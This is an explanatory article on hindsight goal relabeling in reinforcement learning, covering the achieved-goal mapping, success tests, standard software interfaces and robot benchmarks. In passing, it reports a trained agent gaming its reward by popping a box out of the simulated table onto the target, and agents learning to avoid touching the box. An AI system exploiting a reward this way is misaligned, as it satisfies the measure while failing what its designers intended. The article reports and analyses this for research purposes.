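# Hindsight goal relabeling and the hand-specified mapping from states to achieved goals

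## How an agent learns from goals it reached by accident

Hindsight goal relabeling is a technique in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. It suits agents that face many goals, such as a robot arm that must push a box to whatever spot on a table a user names. Early in training, the arm nearly always misses. The technique takes the record of a miss, replaces the user's target with the spot where the box ended up, and trains the agent on the edited record as a success. This replacement requires a rule that determines which goal a given state of the world achieves. A person usually writes that rule by hand, and the choice of rule limits which goals anyone can set for the agent.

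Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known version, hindsight experience replay (HER), in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). It is still the default. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) call it "ubiquitous" for tasks whose reward is a yes or no at the end.

### Rewards, values and old experience

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent is in some *state*. For a robot arm, the state consists of the angles and speeds of the joints, plus the position, rotation and speed of every object. The agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, and an *episode* is one run from a starting state to a stopping point. The *dynamics* of the environment, which the agent normally does not know,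 are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action.

Training aims to find a policy with a high *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, with each later reward counting slightly less. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. Discounting therefore favours the quicker route. A *value function* estimates the expected return from a given state. The most important kind here is the Q-function, Q(s, a), which gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

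Q-learning builds this estimate from individual steps, each recorded as a *transition* consisting of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The algorithm moves Q(s, a) toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. A reward at the end of an episode therefore gradually raises the value of the step that earned it, then the values of the steps before it.

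This update does not depend on which policy chose the action a. Q-learning is therefore an *off-policy* method, meaning it can learn from actions taken by an older version of the agent or by a human demonstrator. An *on-policy* method needs data from the current policy. Off-policy systems usually keep past transitions in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. Two off-policy systems matter below. DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network, for problems with a finite list of actions. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradients) adds a second network that outputs the action directly, which suits continuous movements like those of a robot arm.

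These methods need rewards that vary, and a *sparse* reward rarely does. For example, the agent might get −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, and 0 there. An agent that never reaches the goal fills its buffer with −1s, which give it no reason to prefer one action to another. The usual remedy is *reward shaping*, in which a designer writes a more informative reward, such as one that rises as the box nears the target. This takes expertise. Andrychowicz and colleagues point to an earlier brick-stacking system whose cost function had five fairly complicated terms that needed careful weighting against one another.

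### Policies that take the goal as an input

Relabeling makes sense only for an agent that can pursue more than one goal, and the idea of such an agent is much older than HER. In *Learning to Achieve Goals*, Kaelbling (1993) presented DG-learning, an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is running. The agent chooses each action based on both its current state and its goal state. DG-learning estimates distance to the goal, whereas Q-learning estimates reward. DG(s, a, g) is the expected number of steps from s to g if the agent starts with action a.

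In a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling described a technique very close to relabeling. When the agent takes a step toward one goal, the algorithm also updates its distance estimates for every other goal. A step from s to s′ is informative about getting anywhere from s, and the goal the agent had in mind at the time is relevant "only for bookkeeping purposes". With this "all-goals updating", DG-learning handled changing goals with about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed. However, the work per step grows with the number of situations, and the table of estimates grows with the square of that number, so the method in this form could not go far beyond small grids.

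Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the table with a neural network that takes a state and a goal and outputs a value, V(s, g). The network can generalise to new goals because nearby goals tend to have similar values. In a small grid world, they trained it on half of the possible goals, and it gave useful values for the other half. In a four-room maze, a network that had seen goals in only three of the rooms could guide an agent to goals in the fourth. Schaul and colleagues said they would "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from", and they mostly used states as goals.

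HER takes over this kind of *goal-conditioned* policy and value function, and changes the data that they train on.

### Hindsight experience replay, step by step

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduce the idea with an example from hockey. A player shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard algorithm learns little more than that this sequence of movements does not score. But the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right, and a player who remembers that has learned something about aiming. OpenAI, explaining the method to a general audience with the example of a robot that slides a puck across a table, asked why not "just pretend that we wanted to achieve this goal to begin with".

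In what follows, the *commanded goal* is the one the agent pursued during the episode, and a *hindsight goal* is one that the algorithm attaches to the episode afterwards. The algorithm runs in a loop:

1. Draw a starting state and a commanded goal, and run the policy to the end of the episode with that goal as part of its input.
2. Compute the reward of each transition under the commanded goal, and store the transition in the replay buffer with the commanded goal attached. This much is ordinary experience replay.
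3. Pick one or more hindsight goals. The simplest version picks just one, the goal that the last state of the episode achieves.
4. For each hindsight goal, copy the transition, put the hindsight goal in place of the commanded one, recompute the reward as though the agent had been after the new goal all along, and store the copy as well.
5. Draw random batches from the buffer, originals and copies mixed together, and update the networks with DQN, DDPG or another off-policy algorithm.

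The states and actions in the copies stay exactly as they were. Only the goal and the reward change.

Suppose the state is a string of four bits, each action flips one of them, the agent starts at 0000, and the commanded goal is 1101. The agent flips the first bit, the third, the first again, and then the fourth, passing through 1000, 1010 and 0010 to end at 0011. It never reaches 1101, so all four transitions get a reward of −1. Relabeling adds a copy of these transitions with 0011 as the goal. The last transition in the copy gets a reward of 0 while the others still get −1, so the Q-function can learn that flipping the fourth bit is good in state 0010 when the goal is 0011. Later updates pass some of that value back to the earlier steps. The agent doesn't have to imitate the unnecessary double flip of the first bit, because Q-learning scores an action by the best continuation it has found,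 not by what happened next in that episode.

Practice at reaching 0011 can help with 1101 because the network generalises across goals, an ability Schaul and colleagues had already demonstrated. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that with a strong enough network, the agent can learn to reach a goal it never saw in training. They also describe HER as an implicit curriculum. At first the agent achieves only easy goals, so its hindsight goals are easy. As it improves, it reaches harder goals by accident and trains on those.

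The buffer keeps both the originals and the relabeled copies because a goal-conditioned value function needs examples of reaching a goal and of missing it. According to *SUN* (2026), a recent exploration method, the buffer holds almost nothing but misses early in training, and HER supplies the examples of reaching a goal.

### Why the swap is allowed, and where it misleads

Relabeling is valid because the commanded goal affects which actions the agent takes but not what those actions do. A puck hit the same way slides along the same path whatever the player was aiming at. A stored transition is therefore a true record of the dynamics under any goal. Only the reward depends on the goal, and the algorithm can recompute it.

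Hindsight experience replay (HER) requires an off-policy algorithm, because the current policy would probably have acted differently if it had been given the hindsight goal from the start. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018), OpenAI's follow-up report, stresses how far this takes the relabeled data from the policy's current behaviour. The data in an ordinary replay buffer come from a slightly older version of the policy and are fairly close to what it does now, whereas relabeling changes the goal input outright. The report lists combining HER with on-policy algorithms, such as the popular PPO, as an open problem.

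A subtler problem also arises because the algorithm picks the hindsight goal after the outcome has occurred. Plappert and colleagues imagine an environment with one special action that drops the agent in a random state and ends the episode. Relabeling such an episode with the state where the agent landed makes the special action seem perfect, since it went straight to the goal. When this is repeated for every landing place, the action seems perfect for every goal, even though it leads to a random state. Each transition is still accurate, but selecting goals this way makes lucky outcomes far more common among the copies with a given hindsight goal than the dynamics would produce.

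In a deterministic environment, an action has only one possible outcome in each state, so luck cannot distort what the agent learns. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that HER is an unbiased form of Q-learning if the environment is deterministic and every target state is reachable from every starting state. This result covers many simulated robot tasks and is consistent with Plappert and colleagues' remark that they had not noticed the problem in practice. For environments with real randomness, *USHER* (2022) derives a correction using importance sampling, which reweights the samples to cancel the selection bias, and reports higher success rates in a range of such environments. I think the original argument is sound for the tasks its inventors used to test HER but needs correction for very random ones.

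### The experiments of 2017

The first test was the bit-flipping game with n bits. The start and target are random strings, an episode lasts n steps, and the agent gets a reward of −1 whenever it is not at the target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion states, so in practice an agent using a standard algorithm will never receive any reward but −1. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that exploration bonuses would not help because the space is too big to cover. DQN alone solved the game with up to 13 bits (8,192 states), while DQN with HER solved it with up to 50 bits (about a quadrillion states).

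The gap is striking, but the game favors the method. It is deterministic, any string is at most n flips from any other, and flipping a bit works the same way in every state, so what the agent learns about one goal carries over easily to the rest. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that a shaped reward based on the distance between the current string and the target would also solve the game.

The harder tests used a simulation of a seven-jointed Fetch robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. There were three tasks:

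- *Pushing*: move a box to a target on the table, with the fingers locked so that the arm cannot grasp.
- *Sliding*: hit a puck so that it glides across a slippery table and stops at a target beyond the arm's reach.
- *Pick-and-place*: grasp a box and carry it to a target in the air.

The goal was always a position for the object, and the reward was −1 unless the object was within a fixed distance of it. In the reported success rates, an episode counted as a success if the object was within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding, at the end of 50 steps. Pick-and-place needed some help, so half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. Plappert and colleagues later stopped doing this because they found that training works without it if some targets are on the table.

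Without HER, neither DDPG nor DQN solved any of the three tasks. DDPG with a bonus for visiting rarely seen states made some progress, but only on sliding. DDPG with HER, in its best setting, solved all three almost perfectly. HER also helped when every episode had the same commanded goal, which is less obvious because the user does not care about the other goals in that case. Training on varied goals was faster still, so Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend it even when the user cares about only one goal.

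How to choose the hindsight goals turned out to matter. They compared four strategies:

- *final* uses the goal that the last state of the episode achieved;
- *future* uses k goals, drawn at random from those the same episode achieved after the transition in question;
- *episode* draws k goals from anywhere in the same episode;
- *random* draws k goals from everything the agent has achieved in training so far.

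Every strategy except *random* nearly solved pushing and pick-and-place, whatever the value of k, the number of relabeled copies the buffer holds for each original transition. Only *future* nearly solved sliding, and it did best with k at 4 or 8. Performance fell when k was higher, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute to the shrinking share of transitions that still carry their commanded goal. They conclude that the most valuable hindsight goals are those the agent is about to achieve.

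*Hindsight Experience Replay* reports a surprising result: neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any task when the team replaced the binary reward with several based on the distance between object and target. The paper offers two explanations. A distance reward doesn't directly measure success, which depends only on whether the object ends up close enough to the target. It also penalizes clumsy attempts, so some agents learned not to touch the box at all. On the revised tasks of 2018, which had a tolerance of 5 cm, Plappert and colleagues found that DDPG with HER could learn from distance rewards, though less well than from sparse ones. Sparse rewards therefore still seem preferable with HER, but distance rewards don't always fail. The 2017 reward for the pushing task was also not purely binary. The team added a penalty because the agent had learned to press the box into the simulated table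 and let the contact forces pop it out onto the target.

Finally, the team moved the pick-and-place policy to a physical Fetch robot with no further training on the hardware. A separate network estimated the position of the box from a camera image. The policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, because it had trained on perfect positions and could not handle small errors in the estimate. After the team retrained it in simulation with random noise of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5. The policy never had to react to what the real box did, which made the task easier. It ran inside a simulator that started from the estimated box position, and the real arm copied the simulated joint angles. Given this set-up and the very small number of trials, the results are decent evidence that the learned movements carry over to hardware, but weak evidence for anything beyond that.

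Recent work mostly builds on HER or uses it as a baseline. *ACDC* (2026) uses it as a component in a training curriculum for robotic manipulation. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that relabeling alone leaves much of the collected experience unused, and adds a term that pulls the policy toward actions suited to other goals the agent has visited. Matthews and colleagues return to Kaelbling's proposal and update every goal at once, with a network that outputs values for all of them in a single pass. On a version of the video game Craftax with 512 goals, HER improved its base algorithm only marginally and the all-goals network did far better; on a simpler version with 136 goals, HER outperformed that network. In all of these uses, relabeling can begin only after something has determined which goal the agent achieved.

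## What the designer must supply: a mapping and a success test

Andrychowicz and colleagues ask the designer of a task for two functions. One is a *success test* f_g for each goal g, which takes a state and returns 1 if the state satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. The *goal space* is the set of all goals that a user can command or the algorithm can attach in hindsight, and the *goal set* of g is the set of states that pass its test. The test determines the reward, so an action that leads to state s′ earns 0 if f_g(s′) = 1 and −1 otherwise.

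The other function is the *achieved-goal mapping*, m, which takes a state and returns a goal. It must meet a single condition:

f_{m(s)}(s) = 1 for every state s.

Each state must pass the success test for the goal that the mapping m assigns to it. Relabeling depends on this requirement. When the algorithm picks a later state from an episode and applies m to it, the transition that led to that state becomes a success under the new goal. Lei and colleagues describe the resulting rewards as positive "by construction".

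*Hindsight Experience Replay* gives three examples. In the formulas, a statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

- *The whole state.* The goal is a complete state, the test is f_g(s) = [s = g], and m is the identity, m(s) = s. The bit-flipping game works this way.
- *One coordinate of a plane.* The state is a point (x, y) and the goal is a value of x alone. The test is f_g((x, y)) = [x = g], and m((x, y)) = x.
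- *The position of an object.* This is the version for the robot arm. The goal is a point in space, the test is f_g(s) = [|g − s_object| ≤ ε], and m(s) = s_object, the position of the box or puck in state s.

The number ε in the last example is the *tolerance*, the greatest distance from the target at which a state still counts as a success. Tasks with continuous positions need a tolerance because, as *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, the probability of landing on an exact point is zero. That paper writes its mapping as a matrix of zeros and ones that keeps only some of the numbers in the state, such as x and z from (x, y, z). Many papers write φ for the mapping, and some write f, which is easy to confuse with the success test.

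The condition on m is weaker than it may look. A mapping that meets it exists exactly when every state satisfies at least one goal, because m can return any goal that the state satisfies. The practical difficulty is in the assumption that a designer can "easily find" such a goal, since the mapping has to produce a goal, while the success test only has to check one that is proposed.

### One mapping, two jobs

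A state usually satisfies many goals. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, treat reaching a state as evidence that the agent can reach every goal set that contains it. With a tolerance of 5 cm, a box on a table satisfies every target within 5 cm of its centre. The goals can also differ in kind. Matthews and colleagues show a frame of their Craftax environment in which the player has a stone pickaxe, has five pieces of wood and is standing next to a furnace. Each of these is a separate goal.

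In this situation m acts as a *selector* that picks one of the goals the state satisfies. Selection and testing can use different information, and *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (2023) separates them completely. Its agent first collects all the goals achieved in an episode, then samples 15 of them for hindsight learning, favouring those it has rarely achieved before. This worked better than choosing 15 uniformly at random or learning about every achieved goal.

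In the robot tasks, m does a second job. It is a *projection*, a summary that keeps some of the state and discards the rest, and the success test sees the state only through this summary:

f_g(s) = [d(m(s), g) ≤ ε],

where d is a measure of distance. Ren, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation*, make this formula part of their definition of a goal-reaching problem, and describe the mapping as "a known and tractable mapping that defines goal representation". They also use it to judge how similar two starting states are, so a feature that the mapping drops has no effect on that judgement either. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *MHER*, adopt nearly the same formula and cite the 2017 paper for the assumption that the mapping is available. Their method takes hindsight goals from states that a learned model of the environment predicts, and even these imagined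 states have to pass through the mapping before they can become goals.

Any projection of this kind meets the 2017 condition, since the distance from m(s) to itself is zero. But a mapping can also meet the condition when the success test needs information that m(s) leaves out. Suppose that a state contains one object, that the goals are single words such as "red", "blue", "round" and "square", and that m always returns the object's colour. For a red ball, m returns "red" and the ball passes the test for "red", so the condition holds. The test for "round" also works, but it has to look at the object's shape. A red ball and a red cube have the same m(s), yet only the ball is round, so no formula that receives just m(s) and the word "round" can tell them apart.

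If m is only a selector, a user can still command "round", and the agent earns a reward whenever it happens to produce a round object under that command. But every hindsight goal is a colour, so relabeling never supplies an example of success at "round". The designer can fix this by having the relabeling rule choose at random among all the words that are true of the object. If m is a projection, "round" is not a possible goal, and the designer has to add shape to the output of m before a user can command it.

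A projection may still include more information than the test uses. One of the simulated-hand tasks that Plappert and colleagues published in 2018 requires the hand to turn a pen to a target pose. The goal has seven numbers, three for position and four for rotation. The test requires the position to be within 5 cm of the target and the rotation within 0.1 radians, but it ignores any spin around the pen's long axis, because a pen looks much the same however far it has rolled. The projection reading can therefore be written more generally as f_g(s) = F(m(s), g), where F is any yes-or-no function of m(s) and g. F doesn't have to use all of m(s), but it can't use anything about the state that m(s) omits.

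Current benchmarks still rely on small hand-picked projections. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026), a simulated humanoid's state has 268 numbers, but its goal has only three, the target coordinates for its torso. The humanoid succeeds when its torso is within half a metre of that target. A simulated four-legged robot in the same tests has 29 numbers in its state and two in its goal.

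### A mapping that meets the condition and teaches nothing

The 2017 condition does not limit how vague a goal can be. For any task, a designer could add a goal called "any state", whose test returns 1 for every state, and have the mapping m always return that goal. The condition would then hold, so by itself it does not rule out any task.

The agent would learn nothing useful from the relabeled copies. Each copied transition earns a reward of 0 whatever the action was, so the correct Q-value under the goal "any state" is 0 for every action in every state. If the agent never reaches its commanded goals, the original transitions all earn −1. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Andrychowicz and colleagues used, the discounted sum of an endless run of −1s is −50. The network would learn to output 0 for "any state" and −50 for every other goal, whatever the action.

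A hindsight goal is useful only if some states in the agent's experience satisfy it and others do not. Goals in ordinary robot tasks can fail this condition too. If the arm never touches the box during an episode, the box ends where it began, and m returns that starting position. Every transition in the relabeled copy then gets a reward of 0, because the box was at the new target all along. From this copy, the agent can learn that leaving the box alone keeps it in place, but nothing about how to push it. Andrychowicz and colleagues discard commanded goals that the starting state already satisfies, but their published algorithm does not filter hindsight goals this way.

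A bad mapping m would be easier to notice under the projection reading than under the selector reading. Under the selector reading, a mapping that always returns "any state" leaves the tests for all other goals intact, so the task looks normal and only the relabels are worthless. Under the projection reading, a mapping that returns the same answer for every state also breaks the success test, because no state can satisfy a goal further than ε from that answer. A designer would notice this as soon as a box sitting exactly on its target registered as a miss.

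### What the standard software assumes

Plappert and colleagues turned the two functions into a programming interface, and much later work on relabeling uses it or a close descendant. Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API* documents the current version, which belongs to a package of simulated robot tasks called Gymnasium-Robotics. At each step, an environment has to supply three records:

- `observation`, the information on which the agent bases its actions;
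- `desired_goal`, the commanded goal;
- `achieved_goal`, the goal that the agent has currently achieved instead.

The environment must also provide a function, `compute_reward(achieved_goal, desired_goal, info)`. The designer's code computes m(s) inside the environment and returns the result as `achieved_goal`; the interface has no separate function for m. In the Farama Foundation's source code for the interface, an environment that lacks any of the three records stops with an error when it starts an episode, and `compute_reward` is an empty template that the designer must fill in.

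To relabel a step, a program passes a copy of `achieved_goal` to `compute_reward` in place of `desired_goal`, and the function returns the new reward. The function doesn't take the full state as an argument. Unless the designer uses `info`, the success test can depend only on the mapping's output, so the projection reading is built into the interface.

The mapping can leave out most of the observation, as it does in the box-pushing task described in Farama Foundation's *Push*. The observation contains 25 numbers, including the position, rotation and velocity of the block and the position and velocity of the gripper. The `achieved_goal` contains only the block's three coordinates, and success means that they lie within 5 cm of the target. The success test therefore ignores the block's rotation, even though the agent observes it.

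A designer can get around this with the third argument, `info`. According to the documentation, it holds extra information that the reward needs but that does not depend on the goal, such as facts about the state of the simulation. A designer could put the block's rotation in `info` for `compute_reward` to check. In the example with coloured shapes, `achieved_goal` could hold the colour and `info` the shape, which would make "round" testable again.

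In practice, this route is often unavailable by default. Stable-Baselines3, a library of ready-made learning algorithms, lists the three records and `compute_reward` as requirements on *HER*, its page about hindsight relabeling. The library relabels transitions when it draws a training batch instead of storing the copies in advance, and by default four-fifths of each batch carries hindsight goals. In Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.her.her_replay_buffer*, the new goal is the `achieved_goal` of a chosen step in the same episode, and `compute_reward` compares it with the `achieved_goal` of the step being relabeled. One field therefore acts as both selector and projection. The code passes an empty `info` unless the user turns on an option that, according to a comment, may slow training. Even with the option on, hindsight goals come only from `achieved_goal`, so "round"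 could be tested but would never be used as a hindsight goal.

Tianshou, another library, removes the third argument, so its reward function takes only two arrays, the achieved goal and the desired goal. In an older collection of environments, *Multitask Environments for RL*, `compute_reward` instead takes the action and the entire observation. The projection reading is therefore a convention that programmers chose, and hindsight relabeling doesn't depend on it. But a researcher who starts from the common tools, as I expect most do, will adopt it without deciding to.

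### Relabeling with the success test alone

The formal statement of the algorithm in *Hindsight Experience Replay* lists as inputs an off-policy learning method, a reward function and a strategy for choosing the goals to replay. The mapping m is not a listed input. It appears only in an example strategy, which replays the goal achieved in the final state, and some strategies work without it.

The simplest form of relabeling draws a goal at random from the goal space and recomputes the reward. Matthews and colleagues trace this form to Schaul and colleagues, and note that it requires only access to the reward function for any combination of state and goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need that access, only the rewards that the environment returns for the current task. Plappert and colleagues call an exposed reward function a "necessary requirement" for methods that substitute goals.

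The drawback is that most randomly drawn goals don't match what the agent achieved. In the current pushing task, targets come from a square 30 cm wide, and a target counts as reached if the block is within 5 cm. A circle with a 5 cm radius covers about 9% of that square, so a random target has at most about a 9% chance of matching the block's position at a given moment. That may be enough to learn from. In the bit-flipping game with 40 bits, the chance of drawing the string that the agent has just reached is about one in a trillion. The mapping avoids this problem by directly producing a goal that the agent has achieved.

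Despite its name, the 2017 strategy called *random* draws only from goals that the agent has already achieved, so it still uses m. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried goals close to those that the agent was about to achieve, and found them no better than the achieved goals. That variant also needs m to find the neighbourhood it draws from.

If the list of goals is finite, an algorithm can update on every goal at once instead of choosing among them, as Kaelbling did with small grids and Matthews and colleagues do with 512 goals in Craftax. This too needs only the success tests. A program can also use the tests to build a mapping, by checking a state against each goal in turn and returning one that the state satisfies, provided there is one. With 512 goals, this takes at most 512 checks per state. If the goals are points in space, there are infinitely many to check, but the program can read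 the object's position from the state. A mapping is hard to build when there are too many goals to check and no formula for finding one that the state satisfies.

### How restrictive is the assumption?

Andrychowicz and colleagues call the assumption "not very restrictive" and write that it "can usually be satisfied". Their evidence is the examples above, in which m either returns the whole state or copies a few numbers out of it.

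Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019) argue in *HIGhER* that the mapping is straightforward in the original paper's examples because the goal space is a subset of the state space, and that it is generally unknown when the two spaces differ. "Subset" is a little loose, since a box's position is one component of a state and not a whole state, but the argument still holds because a designer can extract the goal with one line of code when the state already contains it.

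Cideron and colleagues work with goals given as instructions, such as "fetch a tiny light blue ball", in a grid world that the agent sees from its own position. The environment can check whether the agent picked up an object that fits the instruction, so the success test exists. But no simple formula turns the agent's view into a sentence. Someone would have to describe each failed episode or write a bot to do it, so Cideron and colleagues propose learning the mapping instead. Their test world has only 300 instructions, few enough for a program to try each one against the success test. Ordinary language has far too many sentences for that, and it includes goals like "a ball that is not blue", which many different objects satisfy.

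The formal condition can also fail in their environment. An episode that runs out of time before the agent picks anything up satisfies none of the 300 instructions. The designer could restore the condition by adding an instruction like "do anything", but this is the same as the "any state" goal and just as uninformative.

Matthews and colleagues attribute a stronger assumption to HER, that it needs a function mapping a state to "the unique goal" the state achieves. In the original text, m only has to return *a* goal that the state satisfies. If every state satisfied exactly one goal, the success test would reduce to f_g(s) = [m(s) = g], a projection with no tolerance. The 2017 robot tasks don't meet this standard, because a box satisfies every target within the tolerance. HER still solved them almost perfectly, so it can evidently work without uniqueness. Their account is close to common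 practice, though. They observe that goals in most existing benchmarks are target states or observations, with a fixed function from states to goals, and the standard interface returns a single `achieved_goal` for each state.

The condition that Andrychowicz and colleagues set is undemanding, as they say, but it is little use for predicting where relabeling will help, because "any state" can satisfy it. For relabeling to help, the mapping also has to be easy to compute and return goals specific enough to learn from. Both requirements are easy to meet when the goal is the position of a box, but Cideron and colleagues argue convincingly that the mapping is hard to compute when the goal is a sentence.

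Vélez García and colleagues also object that, even when the mapping is easy to write, the designer must decide before training which part of the state the goals will cover. They acknowledge that the original method allows goals that cover only part of the state. But if an agent has been trained to move a cube to a position, a user who wants to specify an orientation must redefine the goal space and train again.

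## How relabeling settles what counts as a goal

A designer who writes m(s) = s_object for a pushing task decides that a goal can only be a position for the box. Relabeling turns this decision into training data. There is a simple argument that the agent will then be indifferent to everything else about the box. It has four premises:

1. *Every hindsight goal is an output of m.* The four strategies of 2017 choose different states, but all of them pass the chosen state through the mapping. Drawing goals at random from the goal space avoids this, but most of those goals are misses.
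2. *The success test f determines the reward for each hindsight goal.* Nobody looks at the episode again to judge it.
3. *Most of the training data carry hindsight goals.* With the *future* strategy and k = 4, the buffer holds four relabeled copies for each original, so four of every five stored transitions have a hindsight goal. Plappert and colleagues get the same share by giving each sampled transition a hindsight goal with probability 0.8.
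4. *Under the projection reading, states with the same m(s) earn the same reward for every goal.* The test has the form f_g(s) = F(m(s), g). If m(s₁) = m(s₂), then F(m(s₁), g) = F(m(s₂), g) for any g.

In the standard set-up, f also determines the reward for the remaining fifth of the transitions, which keep their commanded goals. So no reward in the data depends on the difference between s₁ and s₂, and training gives the agent no incentive to reach one rather than the other.

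The agent may still have a reason to treat the two states differently, because it maximises the sum of future rewards. A box balanced on its edge may be about to topple, which would change its position. The agent is completely indifferent between s₁ and s₂ only if the difference between them never affects what m returns later, whatever the agent does. In that case, the two states have the same optimal Q-value for every action and every goal.

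### A box, a crack and a moving puck

In one example, a cube is 5 cm wide, the mapping is m(s) = s_object and the tolerance is 7 cm. The commanded target is the point (0, 0) on the table, in centimetres, and the cube ends up at (12, 5). That is 13 cm from the target, which exceeds the tolerance, so the reward is −1. Relabeling replaces the target with (12, 5), so the distance becomes zero and the last transition in the relabeled copy has a reward of 0.

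Suppose that in another episode the box ends at the same spot but upside down. The cube's centre is 2.5 cm above the table whichever face is down, so m returns the same three numbers, and the hindsight goal and reward are also the same. From these copies, the agent learns that both episodes were equally good ways to get a box to (12, 5). Boxes do tumble in real training runs. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe the behaviour their agent learned in the pushing task as a mixture of pushing and rolling.

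If the box arrives cracked, the mapping m cannot include the crack, because the simulated state contains positions, rotations and velocities but no variable for damage. A designer could add rotation to m with one line of code, but to add damage would first have to build a simulator in which boxes can break.

No single reward depends on the puck's speed, but the return is higher if the puck stops on the target than if it slides across. Suppose the puck crosses the target in a straight line at a steady 1 m/s. In the 2018 version of the tasks, the agent acts 25 times per second, so the puck travels 4 cm per step and is within 7 cm of the target for three or four steps. Each of these steps gets a reward of 0, just as it would if the puck were at rest. A puck that stops on the target halfway through a 50-step episode gets a reward of 0 for about 25 steps.

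This works only because the episode continues after the first success. According to Farama Foundation's *Manipulate Pen*, which documents a robot-hand task discussed below, an episode never terminates early. If an environment ended each episode at the first success, a puck that shot across the target would be as good as one that stopped there. The rule for ending an episode therefore affects what the agent learns, even though it is part of neither m nor f.

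What the policy receives as input is a separate matter from what the reward depends on. For the object in the Fetch tasks, the two compare as follows:

| Feature of the object | In the simulated state | Policy input, 2017 | Q-function input, 2017 | Policy input, 2018 | Affects the success test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rotation | yes | no | no | yes | no |
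| Velocity | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Cracks | no | no | no | no | no |

Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their policy few inputs to make it easier to run on the physical robot. The policy did not receive the box's rotation, so it could not have righted a tipped box even if the test had required it. The 2018 policy receives the rotation and can use it to predict how the box will move when pushed, but it is not rewarded for leaving the box upright.

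### Why the success rate gives no warning

The published success rate is computed with the same m and f as the rewards. A policy that always brings the box to the target but leaves it upside down half the time therefore scores 100%, even though its success rate is 50% for a user who needs the box upright. The problem doesn't show up in the relabeled data either, because a copy made with the goal m(s) always contains a transition that hits the goal at distance zero, whatever condition the box is in. None of the numbers researchers normally monitor during training would change if the boxes started landing upside down.

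The success test also could not have detected the 2017 agent's trick of popping the box out of the table, because the box did reach the target. To remedy this, the team added a penalty term outside f.

Models that score about equally on a benchmark's official measure can perform very differently on other goals. Vélez García and colleagues compared two models trained on the same recordings of a robot arm handling a cube, one with whole states as goals and one with goals covering varying parts of the state. Both scored almost perfectly on the benchmark's own measure, the position of the cube, but the second model did much better on targets for the gripper or for a cube held in the air.

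### One robot hand, eight definitions of success

The robot-hand tasks that Plappert and colleagues published in 2018 are a useful test case, because the hand stays the same while the definition of success changes. Researchers still use them, for instance in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025). A simulated Shadow hand, which has 24 joints, holds a block, an egg or a pen and must turn it to a target pose. There are eight variants:

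| Object | Variant | What the commanded target specifies | What the success test requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | RotateZ | a turn about the block's z axis | rotation within 0.1 rad |
| Block | RotateParallel | a turn about z, with the other two axes at right-angle steps | rotation within 0.1 rad |
| Block | RotateXYZ | any rotation | rotation within 0.1 rad |
| Block | Full | any rotation, and a position | rotation within 0.1 rad, position within 1 cm |
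| Egg | Rotate | any rotation | rotation within 0.1 rad |
| Egg | Full | any rotation, and a position | rotation within 0.1 rad, position within 1 cm |
| Pen | Rotate | a direction for the long axis | direction within 0.1 rad |
| Pen | Full | a direction, and a position | direction within 0.1 rad, position within 5 cm |

An angle of 0.1 rad is a little under 6 degrees. The first three block tasks use the same test and differ only in the targets that the environment sets. In all the Rotate variants, a block at the target angle passes whether it is at the fingertips, in the palm, or off the hand. In practice, the agent has to keep hold of the block, because it cannot turn one that it has dropped. As with the puck, something the test doesn't measure still affects later rewards.

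A goal can include values that don't affect whether it counts as achieved. The Farama Foundation lists seven numbers in the pen task's `achieved_goal`, including the pen's position, although the Rotate variant has no target position. Similarly, according to the Max Planck Society's documentation for the Real Robot Challenge, a robotics competition, the goal is always a full pose, "to keep the interface the same for all levels", but orientation affects the reward only at the hardest of the four levels. In both cases m returns more than f uses, so one has to read f to know what the agent will learn to achieve.

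The designers also had to decide which symmetries matter. In *Using Tactile Sensing to Improve the Sample Efficiency and Performance*, Melnik, Lach and colleagues (2021) explain that a spin about the egg's axis of symmetry counts because the egg has letters on its surface. A spin about the pen's long axis does not count. Either choice is reasonable, but neither follows from the physics of the hand.

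Tolerances also matter a great deal. If all rotations are equally likely, the share within an angle θ of a given target is (θ − sin θ)/π, or about one in 19,000 for 0.1 rad and one in 300 for 0.4 rad. *Stable In-hand Manipulation with Finger Specific Multi-agent Shadow Reward* (2023) uses a criterion of 0.1 rad in training and 0.4 rad in testing on block and egg tasks, so its success rates are not comparable with those from a test at 0.1 rad.

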